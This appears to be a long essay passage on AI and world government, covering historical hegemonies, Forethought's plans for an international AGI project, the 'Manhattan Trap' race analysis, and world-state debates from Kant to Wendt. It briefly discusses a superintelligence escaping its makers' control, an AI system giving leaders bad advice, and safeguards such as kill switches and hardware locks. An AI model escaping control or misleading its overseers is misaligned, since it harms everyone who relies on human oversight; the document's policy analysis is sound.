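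Kaufman and colleagues present eight case studies, including Assyria, the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before unification, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia until 1900. They counted a system as hierarchical if one political unit dominated most of it militarily. They also checked whether threatened states had formed alliances, strengthened themselves and copied the leader's methods, since these efforts might have failed for reasons outside the theory. They report that hegemony resulted "over and over again".

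Balancing failed for several reasons. Each threatened state preferred to leave resistance to others, and some joined the rising power to share its gains. Rulers were often unsure which neighbour was the real danger. Powerful groups inside a state also blocked reforms that would have strengthened it at their expense. The rising power could worsen these problems with bribes and separate deals. In China, the kingdom of Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the furthest away, gave the others little help and surrendered when it was the only one left.

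Wohlforth and colleagues found that hegemony is likely when the rising power can govern what it conquers, so that each conquest adds to its strength, and when no new great powers enter from outside the system. Modern Europe did not meet the second condition, because first Russia and then the United States joined its struggles from the edges. Today the international system covers the whole planet, so no new power can enter from outside. If AI also made distant territory easier to administer, both conditions would be met more fully than they were in modern Europe.

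Eight cases are enough to refute a law that a balance of power always returns, but they don't show how likely hegemony is now. Most of these hegemonies also fell well short of a singleton. Rome, for example, never permanently defeated its Parthian neighbours. Several countries can now destroy a conqueror's cities from submarines, which no ancient kingdom could do.

Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) asks why nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. At its height, Rome ruled most of Europe's people, and no ruler since has come close for long, whereas China reunified repeatedly. Scheidel argues that Europe's division was a great advantage, because rival states competed and people with unwelcome ideas could take them elsewhere. When Portugal turned Columbus down, he found a sponsor in Spain. When the Ming court ended its major ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no second Chinese state to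 continue them.

Supporters of strict AI control may envy the Ming court's power to stop something everywhere at once. A hegemon could use the same power to stop useful research or dissent. But Europe's political variety brought centuries of frequent war, and wars that were survivable with muskets might not be survivable with superintelligence.

### How the first AGI project could become a world government

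Hegemony could also arrive without a plan for it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI might turn into a de facto world government. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Suppose developers can make AGI follow whatever goals they choose. The first project must then decide who has the last word on those goals. By default this would be its own governing board, which would control the AGI and any later systems the AGI helped to build.
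2. If AI can rapidly improve AI, the project soon has superintelligence.
3. The project is then far more capable than the rest of the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. Unless others intervene early, the project decides what happens to the world. It could give power back by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice.

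This scenario could lead to a world government even if nobody involved wants one. If the first step fails because developers cannot control the AGI, the result is catastrophe instead of rule by a board. The second and third steps depend on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it continues, and how much of it the project can achieve without outsiders. For example, a project that still needed foreign chip factories would have to bargain with their owners. Forethought says only that very fast, sustained and concentrated progress cannot be ruled out.

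A private company is the kind of organisation least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No higher authority can do this to a government, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its models. A coalition would be the hardest to resist, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals outside. Cooperation among governments may therefore make a world government more likely but a dictatorship less likely.

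If this argument is right, lock-in could happen even if the world rejects global institutions, because an ungoverned AI race could leave one company's board or one president in charge of everyone.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the first AGI project would be better run by several democratic governments than by a company or a single state, and that the project's rules should be temporary. It also suggests fixing each country's share of the votes in advance, because a country that could create millions of digital citizens might otherwise outvote the rest.

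The note gives two arguments against including every country on equal terms. The first is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. The second is based on a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join such a project. The first argument is about the variety of moral views that would influence the future. It does little to reassure the billions of people without a vote, who would have to trust the coalition to treat them well.

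### Doubts that AI would give one state dominance

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still managed to build one. Stopping it might have required a war that American leaders were unwilling to fight. American technological superiority also did not prevent the Taliban from regaining power in Afghanistan in 2021. A government usually fights with only part of its strength, and its opponents may care more about the outcome.

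AI could also spread too fast to give anyone a decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain that if AI improved military strength only gradually, other states could roughly keep up by developing their own systems, or see the danger coming and interfere. For a decisive military advantage, the improvement would have to be very sudden and defeat nuclear deterrence. A state that could destroy 95 percent of its rival's warheads would still risk retaliation with the other 5 percent.

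These doubts weaken both the case for hegemony as a safeguard and the fear of it. If no state can gain a decisive lead, none can reliably stop dangerous AI projects in a rival great power. But one or two powers might still control weaker countries' access to AI.

### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar look to Intelsat, a satellite consortium that continued after American control ended. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. But the government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in poorer countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to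 set up a global system with other nations.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Votes depended on expected use. The United States received 60.1 percent, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. If members could not agree on certain matters within 60 days, the votes needed from other members fell to 8.5 percent.

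The United States got this favourable arrangement quickly by promising to negotiate a permanent one later, when everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk. The talks began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

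In this case, a dominant state gave up control roughly on schedule, which is rare. However, the United States still needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and agree on radio frequencies, and it could not have used communications satellites to conquer anyone. Forethought recognises that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade if it expected its dominance in AI to grow.

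### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a plan with a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join as an ordinary member.

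Members would promise not to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations unless the organisation approved the training run and could check that the model would not help much in automating AI research. A run of that size would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips more than nine months at 40 percent of their top speed. The organisation could change the limit as algorithms improved.

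Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get cheap access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

Ownership would determine votes:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers (companies would have no vote) | 23% |

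The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision.

This protection could fail if companies bought the entire 23 percent and the count left out their non-voting shares. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. The only remaining check would be a requirement that the founders agree, which the draft treaty's voting rule omits. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could then rewrite all the rules. Negotiators could easily close this gap if they noticed it.

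Voting rules would not restrain a government that had decided to take the AGI for itself, so the plan adds physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, engineers would encrypt the model weights and divide them so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders cooperated. These measures would help only until the American government made a complete copy of the weights or learned to disable the switches.

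Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least briefly, so that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. But to get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, which MacAskill accepts would bring AGI sooner. He is betting that being able to stop later will outweigh the lost time, which is a poor bet if the project's leaders would not stop when they should.

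The timing of the renegotiation is another weakness. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project could dominate the world long before five years had passed. The other members would then be negotiating with an American government that might no longer need them. They would have more influence if they settled the permanent rules before AGI arrived, but MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to design better rules afterwards, with AI's help.

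The United States would have some reasons to join. The largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and partners could share the cost. They could also provide researchers, and guarantee chip supplies or threaten to withhold them. The US government has so far rejected international governance of AI, and the plan is meant for use if the political mood suddenly changes.

### The Manhattan Trap

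China and Russia would have reason to fear even a multinational project if the United States led it. Katzke and Futerman adopt the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Under these assumptions, they identify three dangers in racing to build it.

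The first risk of seeking hegemony through superintelligence is war. A nuclear-armed rival would see the leading state's project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to hide the project, but such large data centres would be hard to conceal. Its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race, but then the leader would have no safe margin. They might also hold back if they could steal the research, but then the leader would lose its lead.

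These assumptions also make loss of control more likely. Only extremely fast progress would give one state a decisive advantage, and such progress would leave little time to test whether people could control the system. An uncontrolled system able to defeat every army would threaten its makers as much as anyone else.

The remaining danger is that victory would destroy democracy at home, because the few people who control the system would also have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

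This is a strong reply to people who want to race for dominance, since it relies on premises they already accept. It is weaker against people who expect AI to bring gradual economic advantages, but they have no reason to race for superintelligence either.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

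10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections would not have to be very good to provide that much confidence.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone:

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the other state holds back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

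The confidence a state needs depends even more on how bad it would be to fall behind. If the payoff for holding back while a rival raced were −90 instead of 0, a state would need 92 percent confidence even with the other figures unchanged. Governments that put survival first may well see falling behind as that bad, and would then again demand nearly perfect inspection.

Another of their examples shows how a government could decide to race despite understanding the danger. The government thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, an outcome it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. If the government considers only national survival, building looks safer. An agreement that China would also hold back could change the decision by lowering the chance of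 a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about such an agreement. States usually fail to control weapons technology when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian uses, or when checking one thing reveals many other secrets. Both problems apply to AI in general, but a superintelligence project would stand out more because of its size, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded.

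A promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, like the one in the Intelsat plan, would do less to prevent war than giving rivals a share in the physical controls. Rivals would have to believe that the project would keep its promise even after it became strong enough to break it. But the plan gives kill switches only to the founders.

### When the leading state turns autocratic

People in other countries might accept an American-led order because the United States is a democracy, but it might not remain one, and leading in AI could increase that risk. A race favours speed and secrecy, which keep legislatures and courts from finding out what the American AI project is doing. If the project's systems obeyed whoever ran it, a president or project director could use them in a coup.

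A coalition offers some protection, because its members would have their own reasons to insist on checks. Forethought argues that each would fear losing its influence, and that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. But the other members could restrain the leading member only while they held something it needed. Once it had its own chip factories and complete copies of the models, they could do little more than protest.

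Dominance abroad can end a republic, as it did in Rome. By 146 BCE the Roman Republic had destroyed Carthage and taken control of Greece, and no rival around the Mediterranean could match it. Its commanders then began to use their armies and the wealth of the conquered provinces against one another. Julius Caesar marched on Rome in 49 BCE, and by 27 BCE his heir Augustus ruled as emperor. Many provinces were probably better governed under Augustus than under the Republic's greedy governors, but their people had no say in the change and no strong neighbour to turn to if a worse emperor followed.

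## A world state

In a hegemonic design, most of the world's people have no vote on the government that polices them. A world state could give them a vote, because a common authority would replace the leading country. But it would also control all organised force, so if it became oppressive, no outside army could help its subjects.

### Kant's soulless despotism

Kant described this dilemma in the 1790s. He expected constant wars to push states towards a common constitution, much as violence between individuals had pushed them to accept laws. But he thought a world state might lead to "the most fearful despotism", so he preferred a federation of independent states, even though they might still fight one another.

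Kant used "despotism" to mean a government in which the ruler who makes the laws also carries them out, and so treats the public will as his own. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he wrote that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that "a soulless despotism" destroys "the seed of good" and finally decays into anarchy. He therefore feared a tyranny that would end in collapse rather than lock-in.

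Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant would have feared even a world state founded by consent, though some scholars think he objected only to one created by conquest. Fang points out that Kant thought most states had begun in violence. According to Fang, Kant believed that ordinary states can improve gradually because citizens criticise their rulers in public. Rulers have to allow some freedom, because free commerce creates the wealth they need to compete with other states. A world state would have no competitors, so its rulers would lack this reason to allow freedom, and its decisions would be so remote from daily life that most people would stop following them.

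Modern technology has largely removed the difficulty Kant saw in governing so large a territory. Fang thinks it does less to keep citizens interested, because rulers have stronger reasons than ordinary people to use new technology.

Deudney draws the opposite conclusion from the absence of enemies, since rulers could no longer use a foreign threat to justify conscription or martial law. Both effects seem real. Having no enemies would give a world ruler who wanted to govern gently less reason to repress people, but it would also remove some of the pressure that restrains a tyrant. Kant's argument also assumes that a state needs free people to become rich. If AI did most of the work, competition would restrain national despots less, and a world of many states would lose part of its advantage over a world state.

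### The nuclear debate

After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and other prominent Americans called for an immediate world state to prevent atomic war. Craig (2008) recounts in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* how the campaign reached the US Senate, where a subcommittee considered motions in favour of world federalism.

People who thought the bomb made world government necessary disagreed about how to create one. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who had become a fierce anti-communist, argued in 1947 that the choice was between the end of civilisation and a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to build that empire. The philosopher Bertrand Russell preferred total disarmament but did not expect it. According to Craig, he once argued that war on the Soviet Union was the only way to get a world government.

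The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr called world government an illusion in 1949, because a constitution could not make people obey a common authority if they did not already feel part of one community. Around 1960, after the invention of hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, he and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau concluded that a world state had become logically necessary. But they couldn't see how to create one when neither superpower would agree to it. Creating one through war, as Russell had suggested, might have caused the catastrophe he wanted to prevent.

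The campaign had faded by the 1950s, after the Baruch Plan failed. Scholars returned to the idea after the Cold War because of problems such as climate change and terrorism. Most liberal theorists reject a world government but want stronger global institutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. Supporters of a world state reply that such institutions cannot stop a great power from going to war. The European Union, for example, could not keep Britain out of the Iraq war.

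Craig expected the movement to fade again if a country such as China rose quickly and started a new cold war with the United States. The two countries have since become rivals, and the AI proposals governments made in 2026 fall far short of a world state.

He also answers Kant by pointing out that eighteenth-century wars could not have destroyed humanity. This is a reason to accept a greater risk of tyranny than Kant would have, but it doesn't make tyranny less likely.

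### Why Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that a world state would come about whether or not anyone planned it, and guessed that it would take less than 100 years. Like any state, it would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, but it would not need its own army or a single leader. Countries could keep their forces as long as a common authority could command them.

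He first argues that states that cannot trust one another compete to build better weapons, which makes war more destructive. Small political units can then no longer protect their people. In late medieval Europe, for example, gunpowder and artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories.

Wendt does not think weapons alone would produce a world state. Nuclear deterrence can make a stand-off bearable, and states that distrust one another may not hand over their weapons even if all of them would benefit. He therefore adds a motive from the philosopher Hegel, the desire for *recognition*, by which he means legal standing as a person whose rights others must respect. People will sometimes die for it, and they want it for their nations as well as themselves. But a sovereign state can decide on its own that certain foreigners are enemies and kill them, so nobody's recognition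 is secure while states remain sovereign.

Wendt expects the struggle for recognition to pass through five stages:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System of states | Nothing, so any state may conquer another | Strong states conquer weak ones, and equals wear each other out |
| 2. Society of states | One another's right to exist | Limited wars still kill people, at a rising cost |
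| 3. World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help if a state attacks anyway |
| 4. Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave, rearm and attack |
| 5. World state | A common authority over the use of force | It does last, if it recognises everyone equally |

The world can slip back a stage, as it did in the Second World War. Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in his argument, because collective security already seems to give people and nations the recognition they want. But that recognition would depend on the goodwill of other states, since no authority could enforce it. Wendt considers the great powers the main obstacle to a world state, because they have the most to lose. He expects smaller states and armed groups to keep demanding enforceable rights and to acquire weapons that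 threaten even the strongest countries. Smaller states might also merge into new great powers. These pressures would eventually make sharing authority safer for the great powers than refusing to.

As evidence, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BCE and has fewer than 200 today. But the number rose during the twentieth century as empires broke up. Taagepera extrapolated a similar trend and projected a single world polity only by about the year 4000.

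Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, arguing that very little in life except death is beyond human free will. Wendt accepts that an outside shock such as a plague or an asteroid could stop a world state from forming. This is a large exception, because the process he describes depends on weapons becoming more destructive, and a war fought with those weapons could also stop it.

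### Whether an unequal world state would break down

The most important part of Wendt's argument for the question of tyranny is his claim that only equal recognition is stable. Wendt thinks that if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the Second World War, the conquered peoples would either have rebelled and broken up the empire or won recognition as equals. One reason is that suppressing people who want recognition takes a lot of resources. Another, which he takes from Hegel, is that masters gain little satisfaction from the recognition of slaves whose opinions they do not respect.

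If this is right, a global tyranny must eventually fall or reform, but Wendt does not say how long that would take, so his theory is consistent with a tyranny that lasts a thousand years. He admits that unequal political orders have lasted for long periods, because people may put their safety first, believe they deserve no better or be unable to organise. He also expects a world state to be able to prevent secession.

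AI could make repression much cheaper, which would weaken the first reason. The second was never very strong, because members of a ruling group can get recognition from one another. The citizens of ancient Athens, for example, respected one another as equals while keeping slaves for centuries.

If an unequal world state collapsed, the world would return to anarchy and go through the stages again, with all the weapons people had invented by then. Wendt's theory therefore allows for several rounds of tyranny and war before an equal world state appears.

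In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) gives three replies to the fear that a world state would be despotic. He expects a world state to form slowly and voluntarily, much as the European Union has, with democracies insisting on checks and balances. He also points to India, a democracy of more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages. Finally, he argues that sovereign states are already despotic towards foreigners. Iraqis, for example, had no way to hold the United States accountable for invading their country.

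India is good evidence that size alone does not rule out democracy, though Indians, unlike citizens of a world state, can leave. The point about foreigners is morally strong, but people threatened by a foreign state may at least have their own government to defend them.

The expectation that a world state will grow slowly and voluntarily is less helpful for AI. In 2015 Wendt guessed that a world state would take 100 or 200 years to form. If dangerous AI arrives much sooner, a world state could prevent a catastrophe only if governments created it in a hurry, probably during a crisis, when they would have little time to negotiate checks and balances.

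The political scientist Timothy Burns, who debated Wendt at Hiram College, doubts that checks on a world state would work, because they depend on people willing to defend them (*What's Wrong With a World State*, 2015). He thinks people learn courage and a love of justice from their own national traditions, which a world state would have to erode to keep the peace. He also says that technology can help people communicate without making them a community.

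Burns is right that a constitution cannot enforce itself. But he is criticising a more intrusive government than the one Wendt describes, which would leave education and culture to individual countries. Burns also regrets that a world state would offer no opportunity for heroism like Britain's in 1940, but many people would accept that loss if it meant an end to such wars.

### Jebari and Adler on extinction risk

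Jebari and Adler argue that Wendt's theory and two rival schools, realism and liberalism, all lead to a "world system of governance". By this they mean global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with authority that members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state or a close union of states. Some realists expect it because nuclear weapons make independent states too vulnerable. Liberals expect it because trade makes war more costly, international institutions build up over time, and democracies rarely fight one another. World trade grew from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022.

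These theories make conflicting assumptions, so they cannot all be right, but Jebari and Adler need only one to be right. They expect such a system within a few centuries, which may be too late to govern AI.

Jebari and Adler are mainly interested in how much longer humanity might survive. Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed the same each century, the cumulative risk over a thousand years would be 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or 84 percent. Jebari and Adler think global governance could reduce the risk permanently, mainly by ending dangerous competition between great powers. They fear that an AI race would lead to carelessness like that of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979.

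The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that political unity would help much. He argues that the American government already has a reason to protect 4 percent of humanity, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that unity would help by removing the pressure to compete. Their answer is convincing for AI races between states, but a world government could still be careless with its own AI.

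The paper considers four objections: that the reduction in risk would be small, that the system might not last, that it might come too late, and that the Earth is too large for one power to dominate. None is about tyranny. The paper deals only with extinction, which an oppressive government might prevent quite well. It also treats a voluntary union and a centralised world state as similar. They may be similar for extinction risk, but the risk of tyranny depends heavily on whether members can leave.

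Their argument also requires the system to last, because the danger would return if the system collapsed. But an oppressive system that lasted would be a case of lock-in.

### The case against a world state

The law professor Ilya Somin, whose Cato Institute essay was cited earlier, sees three main dangers in world government. From least to most serious, these are reduced diversity and competition between countries, the loss of any chance to leave, and global despotism. The chance to leave matters to him because a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to learn about politics. People choosing which country to live in have much more reason to inform themselves, because their choice decides which government they live under. In a world state they would lose that choice, and voters would have to understand the problems of the whole planet.

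Somin also expects the risk of dictatorship to accumulate over time. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and says the chance over a century would be 37 percent. That figure is actually the chance that democracy would survive (0.99<sup>100</sup>), so the chance of dictatorship would be 63 percent.

Ordinary countries face this risk too, but they rarely all fail together. If ten independent democracies each had a 63 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship within a century, the chance of all ten becoming dictatorships would be only about 1 percent (0.63<sup>10</sup>). The real figure would be higher, because dictatorships often spread from one country to another. But as long as one democracy survived, people elsewhere could flee there and learn from its example.

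A tyrannical world government would also have nobody to deter it from using its weapons. Somin fears it might destroy a rebellious city with a nuclear bomb as a warning to others. Even so, he guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is far below 50 percent. He prefers agreements among a few major powers, each of which would know that the agreement would collapse if it cheated. Such agreements might work for greenhouse gases, because one country's cheating does limited damage before others notice, but a single hidden AI project might cause a catastrophe.

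Bostrom fears that a harmful ideology might capture a world government, which would be one example of what the economist Robin Hanson calls a "single point of failure". In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more entangled, until their owners replace them. Firms and empires decline too, while industries with many competitors keep improving. If a world government decayed like old software, no competitor would be ready to replace it. Decay might free people from a tyranny, but it could also destroy a government that was protecting them from catastrophe.

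Hanson also worries about collective suicide. If one of many civilisations makes a fatal mistake, the others will survive, but a world government could make that mistake for everyone.

A very capable world government could also be dangerous. Hanson has long promoted *futarchy*, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would best achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent any rival from arising while a comfortable human population shrank towards extinction. Because this lock-in would not involve oppression, people might never feel a reason to resist it.

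These critics value competition between states, but competition can also leave people worse off. Assadi gives the example of early farmers in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. They had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming spread anyway because it could feed larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. A world government could forbid practices that people dislike but keep using because they would be at a disadvantage if they stopped while others continued. However, its leaders would decide what to forbid, and they might not choose what everyone else wanted.

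The investor Peter Thiel worries more about how people might come to accept a world government. In four lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he warned of an Antichrist, the deceiver of Christian prophecy, who would win power by talking constantly about catastrophes such as nuclear war and runaway AI. Frightened people would then accept a one-world state that promised safety and held back technology.

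Governments have often gained powers by frightening people, so the warning is reasonable even without the theology. But the great fear of atomic war in the 1940s did not lead to a world state. A tyrant can also exploit a real danger, so Thiel's argument does not help anyone decide how dangerous AI is.

### Whether a minimal world state could stay minimal

Most of these objections would be weaker against a world state that did very little. Wendt said in 2015 that a world state might be "a quite minimalist entity" with authority only over organised violence. A version designed for AI would also control the training of dangerous models.

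| | Minimal world state | General world state |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Who may use armed force or train dangerous AI | Also taxes, trade, education and other ordinary matters |
| Who governs daily life | Individual countries | The world state, or provinces under it |
| What a tyrant would take over | Overwhelming force and an inspectorate | Also the courts, tax offices, schools and police |

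A tyrant would have more work to do with a minimal world state, but a small staff can control a large population through local governments. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service governed nearly 300 million people for Britain with about a thousand senior officials, who relied on Indian subordinates and princes. A tyrant with overwhelming force could similarly order national governments to arrest opponents.

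The authority might also gain power without anyone planning a tyranny. Somin notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power, especially in crises. American federal spending rose from about 2 percent of national output in 1913 to more than 20 percent now. Wars caused part of that growth. A world state would have no foreign wars, but it would still face pandemics, financial crises and AI accidents.

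AI gives officials more reasons to expand their powers than nuclear weapons do. Companies in every industry use it, and as algorithms improve, smaller and smaller groups of chips would become dangerous. A world state that began by inspecting a few hundred data centres might end up supervising much of the economy while still claiming to do only its original job.

It would probably also decide the limits of that job. Wendt borrows part of his definition of sovereignty from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt held that the sovereign is whoever decides what to do when the rules give no clear answer. If a country's new AI system did not fit the legal definition of a dangerous model, somebody would have to decide whether to treat it as dangerous anyway. An authority with the final say on such cases could extend its own powers one case at a time.

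Under a minimal world state that controlled only weapons and AI, a national dictator could go on oppressing people as long as he obeyed its rules on both. By Wendt's reasoning, those people would keep struggling for equal recognition. The world state would then have to tolerate the oppression or intervene in how countries govern themselves, and intervention would make it much less minimal.

Some international bodies have kept to a narrow task for a long time. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, still deals with mail. But it has no army, and countries can ignore it if it goes too far. A minimal world state would be easier to keep within its limits if countries together remained stronger than it.

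Suppose the authority had 30 percent of the world's military strength, the strongest country 20 percent, the second strongest 15 percent and all the others 35 percent. The authority could defeat any one country but not all of them together. If it seized new powers, countries could stop it by uniting, though each might wait for others to take the risk. But the two strongest countries together would outmatch the authority, so they could build forbidden AI unless other countries helped the authority.

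## Safeguards against permanent rule

An authority that could defeat any one country, but not all of them together, would be strong against a hidden AI project, and countries could still unite to remove it. That balance is fragile because the authority's share of the world's strength could grow. Other proposals rely on legal limits, shared keys, expiry dates and inspectors, which also make an authority easier to stop but would sometimes prevent it from doing its job.

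### A narrow mandate

The simplest safeguard is a short list of what the authority may do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra tamper-resistant processor that checks the chip's work and can block forbidden tasks. They would put this processor only in specialised AI chips, not in personal devices, and use it only against genuine threats to international security. The chips could also guarantee some freedom by letting small enough clusters run anything and by giving permanent permission to any task that certain authorities had approved as safe.

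A ruler would find it harder to reinterpret a limit built into hardware than one written into a treaty. But if training became much cheaper, the exempt clusters could become dangerous, and nobody could take back a permission that turned out to be a mistake.

Rules that limit what a power may be used for have a poor record when the people they bind also control the body that enforces them. Hungary's constitution lets the government rule by decree in a "state of danger", but only to deal with that danger. *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) examined the 1,081 emergency decrees issued between March 2020 and the end of 2024. More than a hundred had no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war in Ukraine, the two emergencies the government had cited. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, another decree in February 2026 ended court cases over a levy on local governments, including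 Budapest's. Parliament could have objected, but the ruling party held a majority there.

### Several governments that must all agree

A coalition could require several governments to consent before anyone uses its most powerful AI. MacAskill and Hadshar give a simple model of the benefit in a footnote to Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. Suppose any democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of having autocratic aims. If one leader controls the project, the chance of an attempted takeover is 20 percent. If four leaders would all have to take part, and their aims are independent, it is

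0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.0016

or 0.16 percent.

The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of a shared shock that gives all four leaders autocratic aims at once. The shock might be a war scare, a terrible AI accident, or bad advice from an AI system that all four governments use. To keep each leader's total at 20 percent, the chance without a shock, *q*, must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.20, so *q* is about 0.158. The chance that all four have autocratic aims is then

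0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percent, roughly 30 times the first answer. Adding more governments hardly helps:

| Leaders who must all take part | Risk if independent | Risk with a 5% chance of a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

A coalition would gain more by choosing members that are unlikely to be hit by the same shock, such as countries with different enemies and AI suppliers. But these differences would also make it harder for the members to agree that a particular AI project was dangerous.

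The model also leaves out the possibility that four would-be autocrats might quarrel over which of them should rule, which would make a joint takeover less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that a leader without autocratic aims might give in to threats or bribes, which would make a takeover more likely. MacAskill and Hadshar make clear that the 20 percent is only an illustration.

### Who holds the machines

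In the model, the number that matters is how many countries a takeover would need, not how many have a vote. If one member has the data centres, the complete model weights and the soldiers guarding them, it needs nobody else, and the risk is 20 percent again. Even a small chance of this matters. If there were a 10 percent chance that one particular member could act alone, the risk with four independent leaders would be

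0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.16% ≈ 2.1%

which is 13 times the figure that counting votes suggests.

A Roman law gave Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus joint supreme power in 43 BCE. Seven years later Lepidus's soldiers deserted to Octavian, and Lepidus lost his share of power.

Dividing physical control is meant to make each member's vote count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can release the model until several parties approve. The laboratory could still misuse the model internally, which is a serious gap because the people running the model might be the ones plotting a coup.

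Chips could also be designed to accept new rules only if all or most member states had signed them cryptographically. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could build one of the two processors in every chip, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Other countries could trust such chips as long as the two blocs did not collude.

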